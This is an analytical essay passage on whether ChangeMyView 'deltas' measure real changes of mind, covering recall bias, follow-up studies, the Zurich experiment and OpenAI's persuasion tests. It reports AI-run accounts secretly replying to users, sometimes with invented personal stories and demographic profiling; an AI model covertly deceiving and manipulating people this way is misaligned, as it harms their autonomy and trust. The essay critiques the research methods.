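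The best-known earlier experiment is closer to the forum because it used discussion. As Wolfe and Williams describe it, Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked high school students about their attitudes to bussing, which meant sending children to schools outside their neighbourhood to achieve racial integration. The students then joined small groups of people who agreed with them, except for one member who was working for the experimenters and argued strongly for the other side. Students tended to move towards that person's position, and they recalled their original attitudes as closer to their new ones than to those they had first reported. According to *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, a popular account of the experiment, the next stage came a couple of weeks after the first questionnaire.

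Later research on other subjects has found similar errors. In *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, when people recalled their earlier ratings of their work from home, their answers were usually closer to their current ratings than to the original ones. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* found that older hospital patients' impressions of how their quality of life had changed agreed only weakly with the difference between their earlier and later ratings. It attributed much of the disagreement to faulty recall.

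However, people can also remember their views as having changed more than they did. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* asked American voters to recall what they had predicted before the 2024 presidential election. Harris voters remembered being more optimistic about her chances than they had been, while Trump voters remembered being more pessimistic about the outcome. The researchers suggest that these memories helped people explain how they felt afterwards. An OP who enjoys the story of their own conversion might similarly exaggerate how certain they had been. The delta could still reflect a real change, but the change would look larger than it was.

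### What the original post preserves

Unlike the students in these experiments, OPs can see their earlier view written at the top of the page. Many also award a delta within hours, when they have had little time to forget. If the hospital OP came to believe that they had only ever wanted to admit patients in immediate danger, they could reread their post and see otherwise, and so could every challenger. Misremembering an earlier view should therefore lead to fewer missed deltas than Wolfe and Williams's results would predict.

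The post is an incomplete record of what the OP believed. It preserves what they claimed but not how strongly they believed it, so an OP who has gone from certain to fairly confident may find nothing in it that they now reject. It may also leave out an assumption behind the opinion, and if a reply changes that assumption, the OP has to remember having held it to notice the change. An OP can also reread an exaggerated sentence and decide that they never quite meant it. They may then see the discussion as a clarification and award no delta.

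Most users other than the OP have not written an opening statement of their view. Datasets that include their deltas, such as Priniski and Horne's, may therefore contain awards where the only evidence of the earlier view is the awarder's memory of it.

### Crediting the right reply

An OP who is right about having changed their mind may still be wrong about which reply changed it. Comparing the OP's ratings before and after the thread could reveal an overall change, but isolating the effect of one reply would require knowing what the OP would have thought if only that reply had been missing.

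Suppose that two challengers tell the hospital OP about urgency, an hour apart, and that either reply would have been enough to move the OP from +3 to +1. Without the first reply, the second would have persuaded them, and without the second, the first already had. Measured by what would have happened in its absence, each reply has an effect of zero:

effect of one reply = (+1) − (+1) = 0

The two replies have a combined effect of −2. The OP might give a delta only to the reply that put the point more clearly. That delta would report a real change of mind, but a researcher comparing the replies would label one persuasive and the other unpersuasive, even though both were equally able to change the OP's mind.

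Graham and Coppock's participants made substantial errors even though they only had to judge the effect of a single piece of information. An OP's task is harder, because they may have read dozens of replies, talked to a friend and thought about the subject on their own. But the OP is explaining a change that has just happened, on a subject they chose, and can name the exact step in their reasoning that failed. Liz Weeks's account of why cash isn't always the best gift is much more specific than "more likely" or "less likely". She could still have been wrong about whether she would have reached that view without the reply.

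### Reporting a change in public

The challenger and strangers can read an award, so the OP may say what readers reward without believing it. But saying it publicly may instead make the OP believe it more.

*Opinion conformity as an impression management tactic* (1977) reports an experiment on the first possibility. Participants received either a strong or a weak justification for an unpleasant liquid-tasting task, performed it, and then rated it for an interviewer who had supposedly made a positive comment about it, a negative one or none. Women who had received a weak justification conformed to the positive comment by rating both the task and the experimenter more favourably. An OP may feel a similar pull to agree with a friendly and confident challenger, and might award a delta without having changed their view. But this single result comes from one subgroup in face-to-face interviews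 about tasting liquids, so we can't infer from it how often OPs do the same under a username.

An audience can also discourage an OP whose view has changed from awarding a delta, because admitting the change may be embarrassing after three hours of insisting on an opinion. The forum's respect for people who concede presumably reduces this embarrassment.

Evidence that a public statement strengthens the view it expresses is more indirect. Kelman (1980), in *The Role of Action in Attitude Change*, argues that attitudes change in the context of what people do, which would make announcing a new view part of how someone comes to hold it. The liquids experiment partly fits this idea. Participants with a weak justification rated the liquids as tastier than those with a strong one did, which the paper interprets as rationalising their decision to go ahead. If OPs do the same, someone who awards a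 delta mostly to be kind, and then writes a paragraph explaining why the challenger is right, may end up agreeing with that explanation. In that case, the delta would become accurate only after it was awarded.

But participants in the liquids study performed a task rather than announcing a changed opinion, and they gave their ratings to an interviewer, so some may have wanted to avoid looking foolish for having agreed to the task. If public statements do strengthen views, writing the opening post should also strengthen the OP's original opinion before anyone replies. That would make OPs harder to persuade and lower the number of real changes, but it would not make any delta less accurate.

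The table shows which way each error would push the forum's record.

| What goes wrong | Result | What limits it on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| The OP forgets that they used to think otherwise | Missed award | The original post is there to reread |
| The OP withholds a delta to show that they still hold the main opinion | Missed award | Rule 4 covers partial changes |
| The OP is embarrassed to concede in public | Missed award | Members respect people who concede |
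| The OP uses a delta to praise a reply | False award | Upvotes offer another way to do it |
| The OP says what the challenger wants to hear | False award | The OP must explain the change |
| The OP credits the wrong reply | A real change recorded against the wrong text | The OP may award several deltas |

### Checking deltas against private ratings

Tan and colleagues, Priniski and Horne, Monti and colleagues, and Manzoor and colleagues studied how OPs behaved on the forum. None of them privately asked OPs what they thought before and after a discussion.

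Researchers could fill this gap by asking OPs, as soon as they posted, to rate the opinion in the title and each of its main supporting claims. When the discussion ended, the OPs would rate them again without seeing their first answers. Rating the supporting claims would detect changes like Weeks's. For each delta, the OP could also say how they would have rated the claims if they had never read the reply that earned it. As in Graham and Coppock's surveys, this would show what the OP believes about the reply's effect, which may differ from the actual effect.

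Ratings contain errors of their own. *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data* analysed 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour that the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, put to the same people repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. Most of the change it found looked like short-term fluctuation or measurement error. If each rating has a random error with standard deviation s, independent of the other, then the difference between two ratings has an error of

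s × √2

If each rating has an error of 0.7 points on the scale from −3 to +3, two ratings from a person whose view hasn't moved would differ by about one point. A researcher who found a one-point shift and no delta therefore couldn't safely conclude that the OP had changed their mind without awarding one. A comparison group of OPs who rate their opinions twice before reading any replies would help show how much the ratings vary on their own.

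Asking for private ratings could also change whether OPs award deltas. Graham and Coppock's participants reported fewer changes after they had stated their attitude. An OP who has just told a researcher "I still mostly believe this" may feel less need to show that by withholding a delta, or may notice a small shift they would otherwise have missed. Researchers could test for this by asking a random half of the OPs for ratings, then comparing how many in each half awarded a delta.

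## What posters do in the year after a delta

Private ratings before and after a discussion would show whether OPs had changed their minds by the end of it, but not whether the change lasted. The closest follow-up is a study of where OPs commented over the next year. Petruzzellis and colleagues found that OPs who had awarded a delta were no more likely overall to join or leave political communities on Reddit than OPs who hadn't. Posting on ChangeMyView at all made more difference than awarding a delta. The odds of joining or leaving a political community were 1.51 times as high for OPs as for similar users of r/AskReddit.

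### How the study defined joining and leaving

The study covers about 29,000 people who posted on ChangeMyView about a social or political issue over seven years from 2013. Of these, 13,871 gave a delta and 15,026 didn't. The researchers counted each person's comments in 51 communities, which ranged from r/politics and r/Conservative to r/Feminism and r/Buddhism. If b is the number of comments someone made in a community in the year before their post, and a is the number in the year after it, then the person

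- joined if b = 0 and a > 0
- left if b > 0 and a = 0

People count as taking part if they post at least one comment, but not if they only read. Someone who drops from 200 comments to one is therefore counted as having stayed, and someone who drops from one to none as having left.

The two groups apparently overlap. Petruzzellis and colleagues report 26,074 posters in all, about 2,800 fewer than the sum of the two groups, so some people seem to be counted in both, once for a post that led to a delta and once for a post that didn't. That would make the groups look a little more alike than they should.

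### Why posting went with more change than the delta did

The researchers matched the OPs and the r/AskReddit group on overall activity, activity in the 51 communities and how long they had used Reddit. An odds ratio of 1.51 is sizeable. If 30% of the r/AskReddit group changed communities, for example, about 39% of the OPs would have.

Petruzzellis and colleagues attribute the difference to engagement and open-mindedness. But every OP in the study had just written a post about politics or society, while r/AskReddit posts can be about anything. Even among people with the same history of political comments, those who have just written a political post may be more interested in politics that month, and so more likely to look for new places to discuss it. OPs may also, like Liz Weeks, have been reconsidering their views before they posted. In either case, they would have changed communities more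 often even if nobody had replied to them.

### Seven communities where deltas went with change

Although the delta made no difference overall, it did in a few places. For each community, the researchers compared the two groups by an odds ratio, here for leaving:

odds ratio = (odds of leaving among OPs who gave a delta) / (odds of leaving among OPs who didn't)

The researchers calculated another ratio for joining. In most communities the ratios were around 1 or lower. Seven had higher ratios: r/gatekeeping, r/EnlightenedCentrism, r/ABoringDystopia, r/LateStageCapitalism, r/PoliticalHumor, r/TrumpCriticizesTrump and r/The_Donald. They corrected strictly for the number of tests, so chance is unlikely to explain all seven.

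Most of these communities focus on satire and memes, so the team measured "dramatic language". They scored each community by how heavily its posts used words that earlier researchers had found to be typical of satire, hoaxes and propaganda in the news. Communities with higher scores tended to have higher odds ratios, with correlations of 0.39 for joining and 0.46 for leaving. Dramatic language therefore accounted for 15% and 21% of the variation between communities. These correlations are across 51 communities, not across people, and the word list can't be used to distinguish a joke about a politician from propaganda.

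Apart from r/The_Donald, the communities that delta-givers were more likely to leave were also the ones they were more likely to join. Real changes of view could produce this pattern. For example, OPs who had lost faith in capitalism might join r/LateStageCapitalism, which mocks it, while those who had regained faith might leave. Checking this would require comparing what each OP conceded with the communities they then joined or left, which the study didn't do.

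Random variation could also raise both ratios. Suppose someone's comments in a community arrive at random, at an average of one a year, and their habits never change. The chance that they comment at least once in a given year is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, and the chance that they don't is 37%. So

P(recorded as leaving) = 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 0.23

and the chance that they are recorded as joining is the same. Nearly half of such people would appear to have changed communities. For someone who averages five comments a year, the figure is about 1%. If the delta group had more of these occasional commenters in meme communities, where people often drop in to leave one joke, its odds of both joining and leaving would be higher there. The delta group did write slightly fewer comments in the 51 communities than the other OPs (402 on average, against 439) and took part in slightly more communities across Reddit (110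 against 104). Neither difference was statistically significant, but both are in the direction this explanation needs.

### The ban on r/The_Donald

The most striking case is r/The_Donald, a community of Donald Trump supporters. OPs who had given a delta were roughly 20% more likely to leave it, but here they were not also more likely to join. This looks like people giving up a political allegiance.

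But Reddit restricted r/The_Donald and then banned it in 2020 for breaking the site's rules, including by promoting violence (Efstratiou, 2024, *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*). Anyone who posted on ChangeMyView less than a year before the ban had less than a year to comment there again, whatever they thought of Trump. Petruzzellis and colleagues say that the restriction and ban might explain the result.

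A ban affects everybody, so it can create a difference between the groups only if they posted at different times. The difference in timing needn't be enormous. Suppose 40% of r/The_Donald's commenters left if they had posted on ChangeMyView well before the ban, and 60% left if they had posted in the year leading up to it. If half of the delta group and a quarter of the other group posted in that last year, 50% of the first group and 45% of the second would have left. The odds ratio would be

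(50/50) / (45/55) ≈ 1.22

which is about what the study found, even though no delta had any effect. The researchers compared simple counts, with no adjustment for the date of the post. Timing could distort the figures for joining too. Nobody who posted in 2013 could have joined a community of Trump's campaign supporters within a year, because he didn't announce his campaign until 2015.

### Predicting the change from the post

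Petruzzellis and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict which communities an OP would join or leave. They scored its top five predictions by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct predictions are ranked nearer the top. The network scored 0.20 using only the text of the ChangeMyView post and 0.23 using the person's record of comments in the 51 communities.

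Impressively, one post is almost as informative as a whole commenting history. But the researchers trained and tested the network only on OPs who had given a delta, so its score doesn't show what effect the delta had. A person who posts about feminism is probably interested in it, and is therefore more likely than most to start or stop commenting in communities about it, even if they rejected every reply. To connect the prediction to the delta, the researchers would have had to run the same test on OPs who gave none and find that it worked less well.

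The study also doesn't report the score a network would get if it predicted the same five busy communities for everyone, regardless of the text. Some communities gain and lose many commenters every year, so those predictions might score fairly well. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the 0.20 comes from what the OP wrote.

The researchers acknowledge that their study is observational and doesn't prove that a change of opinion causes a change of behaviour. Efstratiou describes it less carefully, citing it as reporting that opinion changes on the forum "can also lead a user to leave or join" other communities.

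### Can commenting habits reveal a change of view?

Many real changes of view wouldn't affect where someone comments. The OP who decided that the circumstances of a pregnancy can matter to whether an abortion is justifiable had no obvious reason to switch political communities. An OP who concedes a point about the minimum wage can keep commenting in r/Economics and argue something slightly different. Some people comment in a community because they disagree with it, and a convert may stay to argue with former allies.

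Efstratiou provides some evidence that people can stay in a partisan community without sharing its usual outlook. He compared regulars of r/The_Donald who also took part in ChangeMyView with similar regulars who didn't, and scored the news sites they linked to from −2 (very left) to 2 (very right). The ChangeMyView participants averaged −0.03 and the others 0.32, while a random sample of the community's regulars averaged 0.56. All of these people could count as having stayed under a measure based on joining and leaving.

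The overall finding of no difference still rules something out. Suppose that 60% of OPs who gave a delta had really changed their view, along with 20% of those who gave none, and that a share m of everyone who changed their view joined or left a community as a result. The gap between the two groups would be

(0.60 − 0.20) × m

If m were one in 20, the gap would be 2 percentage points, and a simple comparison of groups this large would probably detect it. If m were one in 50, the gap would be 0.8 points, and chance variation could easily hide it. So deltas probably aren't associated with large-scale movement between political communities, but the result provides little evidence about how many OPs changed their minds.

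Another reason for caution in inferring changed beliefs from posters' later activity is that persuasion can affect attitudes and behaviour differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI systems raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, both across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type and across eight persuasion strategies in a second study. A person's choice of Reddit communities is likely to be an even worse guide to their attitudes than whether they sign a petition on the issue they discussed.

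### Asking the same people again

The direct way to measure whether a change of belief lasts is to ask people the same question months later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their experiments, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. A control group chatted about something non-political, and the researchers measured every effect against this group. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies once more.

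| Persuader | Effect straight after (points) | Effect 5–10 months later (points) | 95% interval for the later effect | Share that persisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

Dropout can bias a follow-up, for instance if people who have gone back to their old view are less willing to answer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human answered the follow-up at similar rates, and that the AI's advantage remained when the researchers accounted for differences in who answered.

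If changes of mind on ChangeMyView fade as quickly as those caused by human persuaders in this experiment, an OP could sincerely award a delta and return to the old opinion within a year. Effects on behaviour can fade too. In a related experiment, professional canvassers and an AI both persuaded people to give more to charity on the day, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Fading alone could therefore explain why Petruzzellis and colleagues found no overall difference.

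The effects of forum discussions may last longer than those of these experiments, though this is an open question. OPs choose an issue they want to discuss, read objections from several people and write out what changed their mind, while participants in the experiments were paid to discuss a policy someone else had picked.

### A follow-up for the forum

Nobody seems to have published a study that asks OPs for their opinion again months after a delta or checks what they later write about the same topic. Petruzzellis and colleagues described their study as the first, to their knowledge, to use the forum to examine how online debate affects users' behaviour. *LiFT* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) includes ChangeMyView among five "longitudinal" datasets for language models, but the task is to say whether a given reply changed the OP's view, and it covers nothing after the thread ends.

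A follow-up study would start with OPs who had privately rated their opinion before and after the discussion, including some who gave no delta, and ask them to rate it again after one month and after ten months. It should repeat the original wording and not mention the delta, since some people would want to appear consistent with their public statement. Researchers can't assign deltas at random, but they wouldn't need to prove that the delta caused anything, only to measure whether OPs who gave one had changed their opinion more than the others and whether the change lasted.

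The longer the wait, the more people the study would need. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups at the usual threshold for significance,

people needed in each group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / d)²

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with an AI remained after a month. Suppose OPs who give a delta initially move by one point on the scale from −3 to +3, the others don't move, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If 40% of the OPs' change remained, the groups would differ by 0.4 points, and the study would need about 225 people in each group to detect the difference. If only 14% remained after ten months, it would need about 1,800 in each group. The study would also have to recruit more OPs to replace those who stopped answering.

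The first of these numbers looks manageable. *Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field Experiment* recruited 520 Americans to discuss 20 political issues in private Reddit communities. But those recruits had not come to ChangeMyView on their own, so a test of the forum's deltas would have to enrol original posters soon after they post.

An easier study could use comments that are already public. Raters who didn't know which OPs had given a delta could judge each OP's position from what that OP wrote about the topic over the following year. Many OPs would never mention the topic again, and those who did might be the ones who cared most about it, so they might not represent OPs in general. For political topics, researchers could also adapt Efstratiou's measure and compare the slant of the news sites an OP linked to before and after the delta. This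 could detect a shift even in someone who never left their old communities.

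## Using the forum to score AI-written arguments

Two well-known tests of AI persuasion that draw on ChangeMyView are easy to confuse. In a University of Zurich field study, AI-run accounts replied to real posts, and the researchers counted the deltas those replies earned. In a test by the AI company OpenAI, human raters read existing posts and scored replies written by forum members and by AI. OpenAI never posted the AI replies on the forum, so no original poster could give them a delta.

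The Zurich result is a delta rate. OpenAI's result measures perceived persuasiveness, which is how convincing readers rate a text, not its effect on anyone's view.

### AI accounts on the live forum

The Zurich researchers described their study in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Between November 2024 and March 2025, their accounts commented on 1,061 posts whose OPs didn't know that an AI was replying. The researchers first filtered out posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after 2023. They then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

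- Generic: the AI saw only the post's title and text.
- Personalization: the AI also received the OP's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another model from the OP's last 100 posts and comments.
- Community Aligned: the reply came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

In the first two conditions, the replies came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For every post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and an AI judge compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content before it was posted.

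| Source of the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Forum members | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers also compared these rates with those of individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the study. Personalization had a higher rate than 99% of these users and 98% of the "experts", who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. A user with exactly 30 comments would have needed six deltas to exceed the personalization rate.

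Guessing who the OP was made no clear difference. If the three groups were about equal in size, Personalization's lead over Generic was 1.2 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −7 to +10.

The Community Aligned result is more surprising, because the model trained on winning comments earned about half as many deltas as the others. Perhaps those comments won because they suited the particular OP they answered, so imitating their style didn't help. But this condition also used one model while the others used three, so the extra training may not explain its lower rate.

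### The posts that dropped out

The researchers discarded every post that was later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. Losing 55% of a sample after the treatment is a serious problem if deletion is related to the outcome, as it may well be here. Moderators remove posts by OPs who seem closed to persuasion, so the remaining OPs would be more willing to give a delta. The researchers don't say in the abstract whether they also dropped deleted posts from the human baseline.

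We can work out how much this could matter. With groups of about equal size, the three rates imply about 70 deltas on the 478 remaining posts, or 14.6%. If none of the discarded posts produced a delta, the rate for all 1,061 would be

70 / 1,061 ≈ 6.6%

which is still more than twice the human baseline. That assumption is probably too harsh. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments in all and received 137 deltas. If those totals cover the same posts, and each delta came from a different one, the rate for all posts would be 12.9%. So deletion probably inflated the published rates, but it can't account for the whole gap.

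Dividing the 137 deltas by the 1,783 comments gives a third figure, 7.7%. It is lower partly because the accounts often commented more than once under a post. It isn't comparable to the 2.7% for forum members, which covers only first replies.

### What a comparison with people requires

The study randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, so the comparison between those conditions is an experiment. It didn't assign any posts to a human writer, so the comparison with people is observational, and several things besides the quality of the arguments could explain a difference between the AI and human results.

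The AI accounts answered only posts that had passed a filter excluding recent events, while forum members answer whatever they like. If posts about the news attract more stubborn OPs, the filter made the AI's task easier. The researchers found consistent results across topics, which makes this less worrying.

The AI also had an advantage in timing. Its replies were posted after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes and never more than three hours, whereas human replies can arrive days later. Sengupta and colleagues found that the first reply to a post was about twice as likely to earn a delta as later ones. Doubling the human baseline would bring it to 5.4%, still below even the Community Aligned rate. The Zurich researchers also report that their results held when they controlled for the time between post and comment. That control helps but doesn't fully account for reply order, since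 a reply posted after 15 minutes may be the first under a quiet post and the tenth under a busy one.

The counting method, on the other hand, favored people. The human baseline includes only direct replies to the OP, and it counts a reply as successful if a delta appears anywhere in the exchange below it. The abstract illustrates this with a thread whose OP wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. One challenger first accused the OP of "free market neoliberal thinking", and the OP disagreed. Only a later reply, which suggested paying all teachers more, earned the delta, but the study's method counts the opening reply as a success.

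Effort is harder to equalise. For every post, the system generated 16 drafts and used the one the AI judge rated best. The human baseline gives a hasty two-sentence reply the same weight as one that took an hour to write. The comparison is a fair test of how such a system would perform among ordinary users, but it doesn't show whether AI argues better than a person who is trying hard. The comparison with experts only partly fixes this, because experts also write some comments quickly.

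Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested an AI against human persuaders who had an incentive to succeed. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved people's ratings almost twice as far as human persuaders did. That result makes it more plausible that the Zurich accounts were more persuasive than most people. It gives less support to a six-to-one ratio, although rating points and shares of comments aren't directly comparable.

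Status probably had little effect on how many deltas the AI accounts earned. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that moderators traced the AI comments to dozens of accounts. If there were at least 24 accounts, they averaged fewer than six deltas each by the end of the AI experiment, and the status experiment found no detectable effect of hiding totals that low. Forum members with large totals may have had an advantage over the AI accounts.

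The identity behind an account could matter more. A teacher who replies to a post about teachers' pay can describe their own school, but an AI would have to make one up. An OP who believes the invented story may sincerely change their mind and give a delta, but the same argument might fail if it came from an account labelled as AI. The three conditions didn't vary what an account claimed about itself, so we can't tell how many of the deltas depended on OPs thinking they were talking to a person. The researchers report that forum users never voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments.

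The study became notorious because OPs didn't know they were in it. That secrecy meant they behaved as they would with any stranger, whereas paid participants might say what a researcher wants to hear. But the researchers couldn't ask OPs for private ratings before and after without revealing the study, so deltas are the only evidence of changed belief. The backlash also ended the project, leaving a short abstract as the main account of its methods.

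The Zurich researchers wrote that the Personalization result came close to thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI. That conclusion holds only if a high percentile for deltas means a high percentile for changing minds. The study can't establish this, because its only measure of anyone's attitude is the delta itself.

### OpenAI's percentile

OpenAI used its test to help decide whether new models were safe to release. It published the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. According to the system card for o1, a model from December 2024, OpenAI collected posts from ChangeMyView together with "existing persuasive human responses" and prompted its models to reply to the same posts. Human raters then saw a post with one reply, by a person or a model, and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The test used 3,000 of these ratings.

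OpenAI turned the ratings into a percentile:

percentile = the probability that a random AI reply gets a higher rating than a random human reply

If a model is at the 85th percentile, its reply would outscore the human one in 85 of 100 random pairs. GPT-4o, o1 and two related models all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. A nearly final version of o3-mini scored in the same range, according to its system card (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI reserved "clear superhuman performance" for results above the 95th percentile, and rated both o1 and o3-mini as medium risk for persuasion. These figures are for models that are now old.

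The test's percentiles rank replies, not people. OpenAI picked the human replies for being persuasive, so most had probably earned deltas. This is a much harder standard than the Zurich baseline, which averaged over successes and failures. Deltas could have affected the test only through this selection, since they were not used to score the AI replies.

A percentile also doesn't show how large the difference is. The AI would be at the 100th percentile if every AI reply scored 4 and every human reply scored 3, but also if the scores were 5 and 1. With only five possible scores, ties are common, and the percentile depends on how they are counted. Suppose half of the human replies score 3 and half score 4, while half of the AI replies score 4 and half score 5. If we pair AI and human replies at random, the AI reply scores higher in 75% of pairs and ties in the other 25%. The AI is then at the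 75th percentile if ties don't count as wins, but at the 87.5th if each tie counts as half a win.

The test could no longer distinguish between OpenAI's models because they all scored in the same range. A second test in the same cards asked people which of two short political messages they found more persuasive. The version of o1 without safety restrictions won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o in the December card, and o1 won 53.3% in the January card. By either figure, the two models were about equally persuasive.

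### Do people know what persuades?

The raters in OpenAI's test weren't chosen for holding the opinions in the posts. They judged whether a reply looked persuasive. If such judgements predict what changes minds, the test is a less expensive substitute for an experiment.

Campaigns often ask a test audience to rate draft messages, so communication researchers have studied whether such ratings predict actual persuasion. O'Keefe (2018), in *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness*, reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both how persuasive people thought each message was and how much it actually persuaded. The higher-rated message was also the more effective one in about 58% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

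For *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) gave three older language models ChangeMyView posts on social and political topics, adding the line "You have one chance to change my view." For 100 of the posts, they showed American crowdworkers a reply by one of the models, GPT-3.5-turbo, beside a human reply that had earned a delta. Three workers judged each pair, and in 83 of the 100 pairs a majority thought the AI reply was more likely to change the original poster's view.

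All of those human replies had earned a delta from the actual OP, but nobody knows whether any of the AI replies would have. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that the workers could "only speculate" about someone else's opinion. The workers' own views seem to have influenced their choices. In the 42 pairs where they agreed with only one reply, they picked that reply 37 times. An OP starts out disagreeing with the reply, so a rater who already accepts its conclusion is a poor substitute for the OP.

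O'Keefe's figure gives a rough idea of how far the 83% should be discounted. Suppose the workers' choices are right 58% of the time, whichever kind of reply they choose. Then the AI reply would really be the more persuasive one in

0.83 × 0.58 + 0.17 × 0.42 ≈ 0.55

or 55% of pairs. The true figure could be higher, because raters may do better when two texts differ a lot in quality, and many of O'Keefe's pairs may have been close. But a large majority of raters preferring one text is compatible with a small difference in what the texts do. The same caution applies to OpenAI's 80th to 90th percentiles.

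Ratings can still screen out bad replies, since a reply that nearly everyone finds incoherent or insulting probably won't persuade many people. They are much less reliable for choosing between two good replies, which is what comparing advanced models requires.

### What came after the test

OpenAI hasn't replaced the forum test with a better test of the same kind. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the company's process for tracking severe risks from its models. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer assess persuasion risk before releasing a model. The system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025), published a day after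 the change, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) returns to the subject under the name "harmful manipulation". It calls the company's approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model after release may deal with these risks better than testing it beforehand. The seven-point safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention persuasion. The policy could change again, since OpenAI was reportedly rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

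Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on its studies of manipulation.

Newer tests by independent researchers measure different things from the forum test. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) checked whether models would argue for things like radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. This is little evidence of skill, since a willing model may be a poor persuader. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 4,088 Americans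 discussed 65 policy proposals. They compare an AI's influence on people's views with the results of deliberative polls, which record people's views after they have had a chance to discuss an issue. Neither test depends on a delta or on a rater's guess about what someone else thinks.

### How a delta rate can rank two systems wrongly

Someone could still repeat the Zurich method with two AI systems and declare the one with more deltas the better persuader. But as with curt and courteous replies, the rate also depends on how readily OPs give the award. In shorter symbols,

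delta rate = s·c + f·(1 − c)

where c is the share of OPs whose view changed, s is the chance that one of them gives a delta, and f is the chance that an OP whose view didn't change gives one anyway.

Suppose a hypothetical System A changes the views of 10% of OPs, with s = 0.6 and f = 0.01. System B changes the views of only 8%, but its manner makes OPs more willing to award deltas, so s = 0.8 and f = 0.02. With 1,000 OPs each, the results would be as follows.

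| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| OPs whose view changed | 100 | 80 |
| Deltas from OPs whose view changed | 60 | 64 |
| Deltas from OPs whose view didn't change | 9 | 18 |
| All deltas | 69 | 82 |
| Delta rate | 6.9% | 8.2% |

System B wins by more than a percentage point although it changed 20 fewer minds. If only people whose views changed had awarded deltas, B would still have won by 64 to 60, because a larger share of the people it persuaded awarded one.

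There is a good reply to this. If s and f are the same for both systems, the formula becomes

delta rate = f + (s − f)·c

If people who changed their minds are more likely to give a delta than people who didn't (s > f), the rate rises whenever c rises. The system that changes more minds then gets more deltas, however many awards are false or missing. With s = 0.6 and f = 0.01 for both systems, A would score 6.9% and B 5.7%, which is the right order. Sampling error could still reverse a close result, but false or missing deltas wouldn't bias the comparison towards either system.

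Given what Rule 4 asks for, s almost certainly exceeds f. It is less safe to assume that each has the same value for every system. That assumption is most credible when researchers assign posts at random, use similar accounts, reply after similar delays, and compare systems with similar writing styles. The Generic and Personalization conditions in the Zurich study come close to this, since the same three models wrote for both. The Community Aligned model had learned to write like forum members, so part of its lower rate could reflect OPs who were persuaded but felt less need to acknowledge it.

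How different would s have to be? If there are no false awards, B overtakes A once

s for B / s for A > c for A / c for B

In the example, the right-hand side is 10/8, or 1.25, so B wins if the people it persuades are more than 25% more likely to say so than the people A persuades. If A had changed twice as many minds as B, they would have to be more than twice as likely to say so for B to win. Large differences in delta rates are therefore much safer to interpret than small ones.

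The gap between AI and people in the Zurich study is large. Suppose, to test the most sceptical explanation, that AI and human replies each changed the views of 4% of OPs. If s was 0.6 for people, an f of about 0.3% would produce their 2.7%. For Personalization to reach 18% with the same 4%, even with s raised to 0.9, f would have to be

(0.18 − 0.9 × 0.04) / 0.96 = 15%

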